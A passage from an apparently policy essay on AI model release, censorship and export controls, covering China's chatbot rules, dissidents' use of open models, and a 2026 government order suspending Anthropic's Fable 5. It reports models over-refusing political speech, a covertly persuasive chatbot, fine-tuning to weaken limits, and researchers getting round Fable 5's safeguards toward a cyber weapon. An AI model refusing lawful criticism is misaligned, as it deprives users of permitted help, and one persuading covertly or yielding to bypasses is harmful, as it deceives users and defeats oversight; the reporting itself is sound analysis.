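The regulator also targets services that skip the process. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026, it acted against more than 14,000 AI products and took down nine open datasets, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所. The campaign also covered poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated content, so the total doesn't measure how many chatbots broke rules on political content.

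In China, even AI that runs on a phone needs clearance if a company offers it to the public. In July 2026 the regulator approved seven such services, including Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI. These were its first approvals of models made specifically for smartphones, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). Apple has to use Alibaba's Qwen model and work with the search company Baidu, according to the *Digital Rights Report* (2026), a monthly bulletin from Human Rights in China, a New York group founded by Chinese activists in exile.

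The rules apply only to services for the public, which leaves a gap that matters for release norms. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them at home is not providing a service to anyone, so no provider has to approve the model, watch the conversation or report it. Other laws still cover what that person does with the answers.

Russia has begun to build a similar system. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes a law that took effect on 1 September 2026. Developers who want official status as makers of a "sovereign" or "national" model, which brings state support, must have the model assessed against "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Officials plan to turn these values into a benchmark and have laboratories try to get round each model's safeguards, though the government had not adopted the procedure by early October.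 The law covers models with as few as a billion parameters, some of which run on an ordinary computer. But the assessment is a condition of official status, not a ban on downloading other models.

### The case for models that dissidents can run themselves

The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), which supports dissidents around the world, wants more companies in democracies to publish their models' weights. HRF argues that people can download an open model and run it privately "in any country, under any government", without revealing what they are doing to a company that answers to the state. Its examples include Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta that runs on a personal computer, and SayIt, an app that uses a small local model to read documents aloud without sending them anywhere.

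Jennifer Pan, who took part in the same interview as Roberts, added that users can fine-tune open models to weaken their political limits.

Roberts suggested that such a model could do some of the work of independent organisations, most of which the Chinese government has suppressed over the past 15 to 20 years. Someone bringing a case against a local government may have no legal charity to turn to, but an AI system could search thousands of official documents for evidence and look for signs of corruption. Citizens could do this without attending meetings, where the police might notice them.

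This is a good argument for some uses of open models. How far it extends depends on which models people can run, what they can learn from them in their own language, and what happens if the police find out.

### Hardware

A recent laptop can run Muse Glimmer or Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, another open model that HRF recommends. It can't run the best open models, which can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to work at full capacity, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). A dissident with a laptop therefore has to use a weaker model, though it may be only about a year behind the frontier if Epoch AI's estimate for consumer graphics cards still holds. Such a model is good enough for translating an article or summarising a judgment, but less suited to working through thousands of documents unsupervised.

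HRF suggests a way round this. Tinfoil, a privacy company, runs Kimi K3 on its own machines and says each request stays encrypted until it reaches a sealed part of the hardware, where even Tinfoil can't read it. PayPerQ offers similar access without an account and accepts Bitcoin. HRF warns that the protection depends on how well the sealed hardware is designed, and that this is not the same as running the model yourself. As with other hosted services, a government can also block access, and a user in China would probably need a VPN.

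### Language and political slant

A downloaded model may also work poorly in the user's language. Commercial models are weak in Uyghur and Tibetan, which limits their value to the Chinese police but also makes them less useful to Uyghurs and Tibetans.

A subtler problem for Chinese speakers is that state propaganda may slant a model's answers. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in AI training data and evidence that it can influence answers about China. Researchers found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Both are closed models, but Western open models are trained on much of the same web text and could easily have the same slant. A user in Chengdu who expects an American model to be free of propaganda may trust it more than they should.

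Western models can also refuse the people HRF wants to help. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, asked ten commercial models for material critical of governments and leaders, such as protest flyers and poems. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. The Board does not claim that developers intended this.

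Chinese open models have their own omissions. When HRIC asked Kimi K3 what happened on 4 June 1989, the model suggested changing the subject, although it readily gave a detailed assessment of Donald Trump. Fine-tuning may get K3 to answer, but it can't easily restore facts the model never learned, and most people don't know how to fine-tune a model.

### The danger of being caught

A model that runs offline leaves no record with a provider, but the user first has to get it, which takes a VPN if the download site is blocked. Leaked documents that HRIC describes indicate that China's firewall has become much better at recognising which VPN someone is using.

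Running the model may also be detectable. Researchers at the People's Public Security University of China say they can identify which apps are in use on a smartphone, and some of what the user is doing, by analysing the faint electromagnetic signals the phone gives off. They say this works even when the phone is locked and in airplane mode. HRIC mentions no case in which police have used this method, and simpler ones may serve them better, such as seizing a laptop and looking for the model and any saved conversations.

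How much this matters depends on the person. A student who asks about inflation has little to fear from such methods, but a known activist, whose devices the police may search anyway, has to weigh the assistant's usefulness against the risk that the police could use it as further evidence.

Webster thinks Chinese officials are right not to worry about the common speculation that dissidents with uncensored AI could raise a revolt. Even if an organiser can use an open model in private, reaching many people in China means going online and using the large platforms, which requires passing several layers of identity checks under surveillance. A model can write a good call to strike, but the organiser still has to post it from an account that the authorities can probably trace. Webster adds that if discontent became so widespread that the police couldn't contain it, the government would be in danger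 with or without AI.

This argument is persuasive about mass organising in China. It is less persuasive about autocracies with weaker controls on identity, and it mostly doesn't apply to private uses, since someone who wants to understand a court procedure or a famine doesn't need a large audience. It also helps explain why the Chinese government closely supervises chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, yet has so far let companies publish weights, which few citizens can use to reach a crowd.

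### What Beijing students did with an open internet

All of this assumes that people want the information their government hides. Chen and Yang (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, before chatbots were common. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing. They set aside 331 who already used tools to get past the firewall and randomly divided the rest into groups.

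Some students got nothing, while others got 18 months of free access to a fast, reliable tool that was worth $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. Most of the students with access were also sent messages for four months encouraging them to read foreign news. Another group received only the messages, to test whether these changed anything by themselves.

Free access alone had very little effect. Only 55% of the students who were given just the tool activated it, while 86% of those who won a free account with a video service activated that within a week. Active users of the tool spent their time on Google, YouTube and social media, and fewer than 5% of them regularly visited foreign news sites.

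The encouragement began with two months of newsletters describing blocked news sites and explaining that they covered sensitive events differently, but the students still didn't read the sites. Then came four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for an answer that students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Those who had activated the tool began to spend 5.6 minutes a week on the site. Even paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes.

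The habit continued after the payments ended, and more than a year after the last quiz, 23% of the encouraged students paid to keep the tool. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that their trust in the government was 21.3% lower than that of students without access, and that 64% more of them planned to attend graduate school abroad. But they were no more likely to protest. When a student who read foreign news knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too.

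Chen and Yang doubt that fear had kept the students away from foreign news, since $2.50 would hardly have overcome it. When asked directly, 68.9% of the students said they did not completely trust the central government, and a method that concealed individual answers gave almost the same figure. The students had apparently underestimated the value of foreign news. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang said in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019).

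The participants were mostly students at an elite university, and when the experiment began China had no law that explicitly regulated the use of VPNs. Fear could play a larger part now, or among people with more to lose.

### From an open internet to a chatbot

Suppose a developer publishes a small model that is fluent in Chinese and answers political questions frankly. Chen and Yang's result suggests that few people would use it for politics. Most would have little reason to install it, because domestic apps already meet their everyday needs. China's AI apps had 499 million monthly users by May 2026, according to TechNode (2026). Announcing that the model was uncensored would probably achieve as little as the newsletters did.

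Chatbot users don't need to know which newspaper to trust or where to find it. But they still have to ask, and someone who has never heard of the 1989 massacre won't ask about it. Everyday use may not bring it up either. In the eight-week American experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot, many users never reached the subject the chatbot was meant to raise.

The response to China's sudden blocking of Instagram in September 2014 is a more hopeful precedent. According to research cited by Chen and Yang, many users looked for ways around the firewall to get their photographs back. Once they had one, they also visited other blocked sites, including political ones, for the first time. Censored chatbots can cause similar annoyance. Pan was using DeepSeek to plan a visit to the Great Wall when Mao Zedong came up, and the service deleted the whole conversation, including the ticket prices. An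 open model that was better at ordinary tasks might attract people who would not seek out one advertised as "uncensored".

A news outlet run by exiles could borrow the idea of the quizzes by connecting an open model to its archive and offering readers a few questions each day, so that they wouldn't have to know what to ask. It is unclear whether this would work, as nobody seems to have run an experiment like Chen and Yang's with a chatbot. This uncertainty matters less for HRF's case, because dissidents already know what they are looking for.

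### An illustration with invented numbers

Commey's formula for what a release adds multiplies the model's usefulness by the chance that a user still lacks a substitute for it. Suppose a state finds substitutes for a withheld model at a rate of 2 a year and its citizens at a rate of 0.2. After one year, the chance of still lacking one is exp(−2), or about 0.14, for the state and exp(−0.2), or about 0.82, for its citizens.

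| Assumption | Added to the state | Added to citizens |
|---|---|---|
| The model is equally useful to both | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| It is ten times as useful to the state | 1.35 | 0.82 |
| It is equally useful, but citizens can't use it | 0.14 | 0 |

In the first case, the release helps citizens far more than the state, because the state would probably have had something similar anyway. In the second, it helps the state more. A release starts to favor the state once the model is about six times as useful to the state as to citizens.

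Even partial blocking can matter. If the model is equally useful to citizens and the state, but only one citizen in ten can and does use it, the citizens' gain falls to about 0.08, less than the state's. Citizens gain more than the state only if more than about one in six use it, and usage among Chen and Yang's students was well below that when they had access without encouragement.

The units measure capability rather than welfare, so a small gain for the secret police could still do enough harm to outweigh a larger gain for citizens. Usefulness also varies with the task. A model that sorts millions of private messages is very useful to a ministry that holds them and almost useless to a citizen who doesn't. One that explains how to appeal against a demolition order is more useful to the person whose house is due to be demolished than to the ministry.

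## Export controls and bans on access

An ideal provider would help the tenant fight the demolition order but turn away the ministry with the private messages. But finding out what each customer is doing takes a lot of work, so governments and companies mostly sort people by things that are easier to check, such as where they live, their nationality or who owns their employer. Drexel and Withers called for a rule of this kind in 2023 that would limit exports of the most advanced models.

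### How an export control works

Cremean (2026) defines American export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls that matter most for AI. BIS usually puts an item on a control list, names the destinations for which exporters need a licence, and then grants or refuses each application. For the most sensitive items it starts from a "presumption of denial", so the applicant must argue for an exception.

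Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). For example, an engineer in Texas who shows a controlled design to an Iranian colleague has exported it to Iran. BIS can also bypass its public list and impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. It has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

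Export controls depend on the exporter being able to withhold an item and identify its recipient. Exporters can do this with chips, and with model weights that a company keeps private, provided nobody steals them. They cannot do it with published weights, because anyone can download them anonymously and nobody can recall the copies. American export law also generally does not cover published information, so a developer might need a licence to send its weights to a Chinese ministry but not to post them online, where any ministry could download them.

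*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. For the weights themselves, the last chokepoint is just before publication. A control applied then also keeps the weights from domestic users, so it is effectively a ban on open release. The Chinese government was reportedly considering a similar measure in July 2026, when *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said it might restrict exports of Chinese AI, including open-weight models.

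### The AI Diffusion rule

The United States first put model weights on its control list in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The AI Diffusion rule was mostly about chips, but it also covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. That much training would take about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips 100 days at 40% of their top speed. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), exporters would need a licence to send such weights to any country, with a presumption of denial. The rule also covered some models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

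The exceptions made the rule much less strict. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could move their own weights without a licence to any country not under an American arms embargo. Such embargoes covered China and Russia but not Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. An American developer could therefore have run a controlled model in a data centre in Riyadh, as long as it met the rule's security conditions.

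BIS exempted all open weights, as well as any closed model less powerful than the best open one, however much computing power had gone into training it. The second exemption wrote a marginal risk test into law. It also meant that whoever published the strongest open model, even a Chinese company, would determine how powerful a closed model had to be before the American government could control it.

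Repression was part of the official reasoning. BIS listed mass surveillance among the abuses that advanced models could support, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that countries of concern were already using AI, including American AI, for such purposes. But the rule sorted countries by their alliances and their handling of security, without a separate test of how governments treated their citizens.

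The rule on exporting closed weights would also have missed nearly all the known cases. The Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT used an open model, and the officials who asked ChatGPT for surveillance proposals used hosted accounts, so neither group needed exported closed weights. The rule was better suited to stopping the sale of a private model or theft from a poorly guarded foreign data centre, but there is little public evidence about either.

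On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, so nobody found out how well the rule worked. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

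### Countries and owners that companies refuse

Companies had meanwhile set their own limits on which countries could use their models. OpenAI publishes a list of countries where people may use its services, and China is not on it. Many Chinese developers used the API anyway. In June 2024, OpenAI warned them that it would start blocking traffic from unsupported places on 9 July. Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Zhipu AI, promptly offered to help affected developers move to their models. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, said that nothing had changed for its customers in China.

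Blocking access by location stops people who don't try hard to get around it. People linked to Chinese police and government contractors used VPNs to get past OpenAI's block, and the company was still finding their accounts in 2026. The block probably had more effect on businesses, which need a reliable connection and a contract, and it gave them a reason to build on Chinese models instead.

In September 2025, Anthropic tried to stop Chinese groups from signing up through subsidiaries in countries such as Singapore. It barred any company, wherever it operated, that was more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported countries. Anthropic argued that the law in those countries could force companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that such companies could use Claude to support the military or distil it to build rival models.

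Ownership is a better guide than location to who can give a company orders, but it is still a crude one. Anthropic's ownership rule bars the Singapore office of a Chinese food-delivery firm, even if the office only wants a customer service chatbot. It allows a surveillance contractor in which a Chinese group holds 45%, unless Anthropic bars the contractor under another rule. A government can also direct a company without owning any of it.

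### The order against Fable 5

Restricting access by nationality faced its hardest test in June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for selected defenders. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing power, had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the White House learned of the finding. Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

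On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that both models were going offline for everybody. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off Americans as well to comply. Its older models stayed available.

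#### The two accounts of the danger

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the threat. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, gave the fullest public account of the government's case, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards to obtain something close to a working cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the export control as a last resort when the company refused. He said Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety.

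Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported another motive. A person familiar with the matter said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would have been the best reason for using export law rather than some other power, but the public evidence for it is thin. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) noted that the source of the suspicion was unclear. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company, which doesn't allow use of its products from China.

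Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said that the technique exposed only a few minor flaws, and that if such a finding were generally enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, almost all new releases would stop. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, reported that weaker models could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. These included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small older model, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which an order to Anthropic could not take offline.

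If those tests are right, the behaviour that alarmed the government added almost no risk. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and neither Amazon's report nor the government's evidence is public. However, anyone with the report can easily check the claim, and Anthropic made it while working with officials who had the report. The government's stronger argument would be that one flaw in the safeguards suggested others, which could give users access to capabilities well beyond those of Kimi K2.7. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find a more general bypass eventually.

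#### Whether access is an export

Lawyers disagreed about what the government was entitled to control. Rozenshtein separates a model's weights, its dangerous outputs and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's computers when somebody uses Fable 5. Controlling them would therefore affect mainly the company's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards. The legal case for controlling access is the weakest, while the case for controlling outputs is arguable because the law covers information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks.

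The letter nevertheless treated access as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export control law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

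One of the letter's two legal grounds was a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis. But the rule is about particular users in particular countries, and Commerce used it to cover ordinary people in countries such as Canada and Kenya. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

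#### How access came back

The government loosened the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

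By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless programming requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about bypasses, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with an industry standard. As a first step, it proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily people can find the method. The first score applies the marginal risk test to a flaw in a model's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored very low on it.

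None of these conditions concerned nationality. The government cut off foreigners because export law was the tool available, and it restored their access once a filter applied equally to all users. This supports the view that the real concern was the safeguard. An American criminal who could bypass it would have been as dangerous as a foreign one, but the letter, read literally, did not restrict his access.

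#### Critics and defenders of the order

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, gives the best case for acting so broadly. It describes the view that officials who fear a dangerous ability is reaching foreigners should stop the export first and argue about the technical details later. A wrongful suspension costs some weeks of business, but the leak of an attack tool can't be undone. That reasoning would justify a short emergency stop, but it does less to explain why officials needed two weeks to let Anthropic's foreign engineers back in.

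Most of the published criticism concerned procedure. The libertarian Cato Institute complained that the public learned of the decision from Anthropic, that no company could have known the standard in advance, and that rivals with similar models had received no such letter. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, noted that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before launch. Others suspected a grudge, since Anthropic was already in court with the administration over a Pentagon blacklisting. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called it bad policy to use export controls selectively on a disfavoured firm. The suspicion of a grudge has some support, but two weeks later OpenAI also limited its next models to a small group at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

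People abroad worried less about procedure than about dependence. In India, Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, described businesses that lost, overnight, a model they had built their work around. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, answered that Europeans should not see the order as a deliberate weapon against allies, whatever its merits. He may well be right about the motive, but a company in Lyon that lost its model for 19 days still has a reason to want a supplier whose service Washington cannot block.

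In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, recalls that strict controls on night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption encouraged foreign buyers to look elsewhere and foreign companies to build alternatives. Loose controls, however, let the technology leak to rivals. Reinsch thinks there may be no right answer, and advises the United States to put its effort into staying ahead.

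Better identity checks, such as asking every user for a passport, would not have made the order workable, because many people use the models without dealing with the provider. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written for the law firm's business clients, warns that companies have built such models into sales platforms, programming tools and automated agents. A US hospital, for example, would have had to work out which of its employees were foreign and whether any program they used sent requests to Fable 5. The checks would also expose the people HRF wants to protect, because a Belarusian journalist who had to upload a passport could no longer use the service anonymously.

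### Selling to autocracies

Western companies have also taken on autocratic governments as customers and partners. In May 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply an initial 18,000 advanced chips to HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company. The announcement came on the day BIS announced the end of the Diffusion rule, while President Trump was in Riyadh. Later that month OpenAI announced a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi with G42, an Emirati company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42 the year before.

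Supporters of such deals want to do what Reinsch calls "flood the zone". They argue that if American technology becomes the world standard, its makers will earn the money to develop the next generation, and buyers will have less reason to turn to China. The argument also has some merit for people living under autocracies. A Saudi student gains from a good assistant, and a government that cannot buy American may buy Chinese, leaving no foreign supplier able to object to what it does. But an American supplier may not object either if it wants to keep the contract. Reinsch also warns that mass exports will inevitably reach rivals through careless sellers or smugglers.

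Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a message to staff that taking investment from the Gulf would probably enrich dictators, but that staying at the frontier without that money would be much harder. WIRED published the message in July 2025.

In 2026, the French developer Mistral went beyond hosting and announced a partnership with HUMAIN. HRF reports that the companies plan to expand data centres, build models suited to Saudi Arabia and its region, and bring AI to regulated industries. The companies call their aim "sovereign AI", meaning that Saudi organisations control the data, models and computers themselves.

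The Fable 5 order gave a Saudi bank a new reason to run its own model, since a US government order could not then cut off its access. Its customers' records would also stay in the country, and Arabic speakers may get better models than a company in California would build for them. HRF worries that the same arrangement could strengthen surveillance and censorship, though it has not reported that Mistral's models are being used for either.

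The term "sovereign" matters for release norms because a supplier cannot monitor a model that runs on the customer's own machines, just as it cannot monitor a downloaded one. Mistral publishes many of its models, so the Saudi government could have downloaded those weights for free. The partnership adds local training and help from Mistral's engineers in adapting the model, which are often harder to get than the weights. A contract can at least forbid some uses and allow inspections, whereas someone who downloads a model has made few promises that anyone can check.

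Technology sold to one government can also reach others. HRF reports that Kazakhstan is expanding a $190 million partnership with Presight AI, an Emirati company in the G42 group that sells face recognition and AI-assisted policing. The partnership is to build systems that combine data from transport, sensors and cameras in Kazakhstan's two biggest cities. HRF doesn't report that the project uses any American model, but a supplier that approves of G42's plans for Abu Dhabi should also ask who G42's subsidiaries sell to.

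### Apple's model for China

Apple is in a different position because it mainly wants to sell phones. China's content rules for public AI services keep Apple from offering its usual AI features there. According to HRF, Apple has reportedly trained a separate model for Chinese users with Alibaba's help, and this model may therefore repeat the Communist Party's account of events and leave out human rights abuses. Apple had already removed messaging apps and censorship-circumvention tools from its Chinese app store.

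In Apple's defence, a Chinese customer who couldn't get these features on an iPhone would buy a phone from Huawei or Xiaomi and get a model censored under the same rules. By the marginal risk test, then, Apple's model hardly changes what people in China can find out. Apple's features also run partly on the device, which may keep some requests from other companies.

As with open weights, this defence works for one company but not for all of them together. If foreign firms agree one after another to train their products to omit what the government wants left out, the government never has to choose between its rules and the products its citizens want. Apple may have more bargaining power than most, since many Chinese people depend on it for their jobs, but it also has more to lose. Its removal of apps does more identifiable harm than its model, because it takes away tools people could have used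 to reach an uncensored model.

Export controls would do little here. The Chinese government gains no capability that it lacked, and the people affected are the customers.

### Nationality and use

Nationality is a poor guide to repressive use. A ban on foreign nationals would block a Chinese dissident on a student visa in Boston as well as the officer in Beijing who reads the dissident's posts, but it would not block an American citizen who works for a Gulf security contractor. A list of autocracies would also miss some repressive use. HRF reports that officials used face recognition to track student protesters in India, which such a list would leave out because voters there can remove their government.

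Evasion makes blocking by country less accurate. As an invented example, suppose a hosted model has 10 million ordinary users, a million of them in countries the provider blocks, and 1,000 accounts that belong to offices hunting dissidents, 800 of them in the same countries. A perfect block would stop 80% of the repressive accounts and 10% of the ordinary ones, a ratio of 8 in Anderljung and Hazell's formula. But a police contractor will try harder to get past the block than someone planning a holiday. If nine in ten of the repressive offices in those countries get past it and only two in ten ordinary users do, the block stops 8% of each group, which is no better than closing accounts at random. The pattern fits what OpenAI found, since the Chinese officials it caught had all got past its block.

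Location and ownership are still good reasons to look more closely at a customer, particularly for large contracts, which require a bank account and a legal address. A provider can ask a company in a high-risk country what it is building before selling to it, as a first step toward a rule based on use.

Export law already contains some rules of this type. The provision on military intelligence is one, when officials apply it to the countries it names. In October 2019 the Commerce Department also restricted exports to 28 Chinese organisations for their part in repression in Xinjiang. Most were police bodies, but they also included iFlyTek, the company behind Shanghai's 206 System. Choosing targets by their conduct is much closer to what Drexel and Withers cared about than banning exports to a whole country. The restrictions did not stop iFlyTek from developing its own language model, and they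 do not cover published weights.

A rule on how hosted models may be used would first need a definition that a reviewer can apply. A ban on all surveillance would stop a shop from checking its cameras for thieves. A ban on identifying people because of their politics, religion or ethnicity, or on removing lawful criticism of a government, would be narrower and easier to test. Some requests would still be ambiguous, because a program that sorts posts for moderators works the same way whether they are looking for fraud or dissent.

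The provider would also need to know who is behind the account. A check on only the sellers who promoted the Qianyue surveillance tool might have found just a small software business. Contracts would have to require such sellers to disclose their government customers, penalize them for lying, and allow the provider to cut them off. Someone other than the provider should hear appeals, so that a wrongly banned charity could challenge the decision.

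Finally, someone has to be able to see how the model is used. That rules out open weights and most sovereign deployments, unless the customer accepts inspections. Ordinary users also lose some privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and records that could expose a secret policeman could also put an activist at risk if a government obtained them. A provider can reduce this danger by storing less and refusing demands from governments that persecute people for what they ask, but it still needs access to conversations to monitor them.

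A rule about use also has to apply to friendly governments. Anthropic had such a rule before the Fable 5 dispute, and refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation it had never given to an American firm.

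## Chinese open models as a reason to release

A rule about use binds only the companies that a government can reach or that adopt it themselves. A surveillance contractor that Anthropic turns away can download Qwen or Kimi the same afternoon. Supporters of open release build an argument against Western restraint on this fact:

1. Chinese developers publish capable open-weight models.
2. If Western developers hold theirs back, people around the world will build on the Chinese ones.
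3. The Chinese models carry state censorship and propaganda.
4. Western restraint therefore spreads the authoritarian influence that its supporters hoped to contain.

An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, made an early version of the argument, warning that limits on Western open models would let China extend its influence into the world's AI infrastructure, which would then embody "techno-authoritarian values". The article offered little evidence on whether a Western model would keep anyone from choosing a Chinese one, or on how much a Chinese model's politics affects its users, but there is now evidence on both questions.

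### How widely people use Chinese models

The first premise is true. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives its score as 337, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, and its weights had come out two days earlier. So an American substitute exists, and Raschka estimates that it is only about three months behind Kimi, based on when closed models first reached those scores.

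Kimi is also cheap. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's price as half that of Claude Opus 5.5. Because the weights are published, other companies can host the model and compete on price.

The most careful count of open-model use is *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face. Cumulative downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American models in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 the Chinese lead was 428 million downloads. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for most of the Chinese total.

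In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. According to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), by CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, the 3 billion is a running total across all platforms, while the Google and Meta figures cover only Hugging Face in 2026. On that narrower basis, Qwen had about 2 billion downloads, which is about five times Google's total rather than seven.

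Developers can switch to Chinese models quickly, as they have in South Korea. Chinese models were the basis of 1.2% of new South Korean releases on Hugging Face in 2023 and 49.3% in the first eight months of 2026, according to a South Korean think tank's study reported in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*).

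| Measure | Chinese models | Others | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of leading language models | 1.15 billion | US 723 million, Europe 163 million | To March 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| New adaptations of those models | 70% | Europe 4% | February 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| Downloads on Hugging Face, by developer | Qwen 2.05 billion | Google 418 million, Meta 227 million | 2026, to mid-August | CCPIT |
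| Base of new South Korean models | 49.3% | US 35.9%, South Korea 14.9% | January to August 2026 | Ma |

Downloads are a rough measure of use, because an automated test that fetches the same model every night adds a download each time, while a bank that serves a million customers from one copy adds only one. Lambert and Brand also looked at OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many companies' models. Among the leading open models there, the Chinese share of the text processed rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. By August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models of any kind on OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. These figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they represent cost-conscious developers better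 than the whole market.

### Whether Western restraint is the reason

The second premise also says why people adopt Chinese models, namely that Western ones are missing. That part is much weaker.

Western companies, including Google with its Gemma models and the French company Mistral, kept releasing models, but Lambert and Brand found that Qwen still pulled ahead. In Japan, developers preferred Qwen to Llama because it handled Japanese well and its licence put fewer limits on commercial use. A Western company could match these ordinary commercial advantages without changing its view of what is too dangerous to publish.

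Developers also don't seem especially attached to Chinese models, and they use good American ones when companies publish them. Since 2023, the lead has passed from Mistral to Meta and then to Qwen and DeepSeek. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for its size. Two American models, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, reached about 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 fell well short of theirs.

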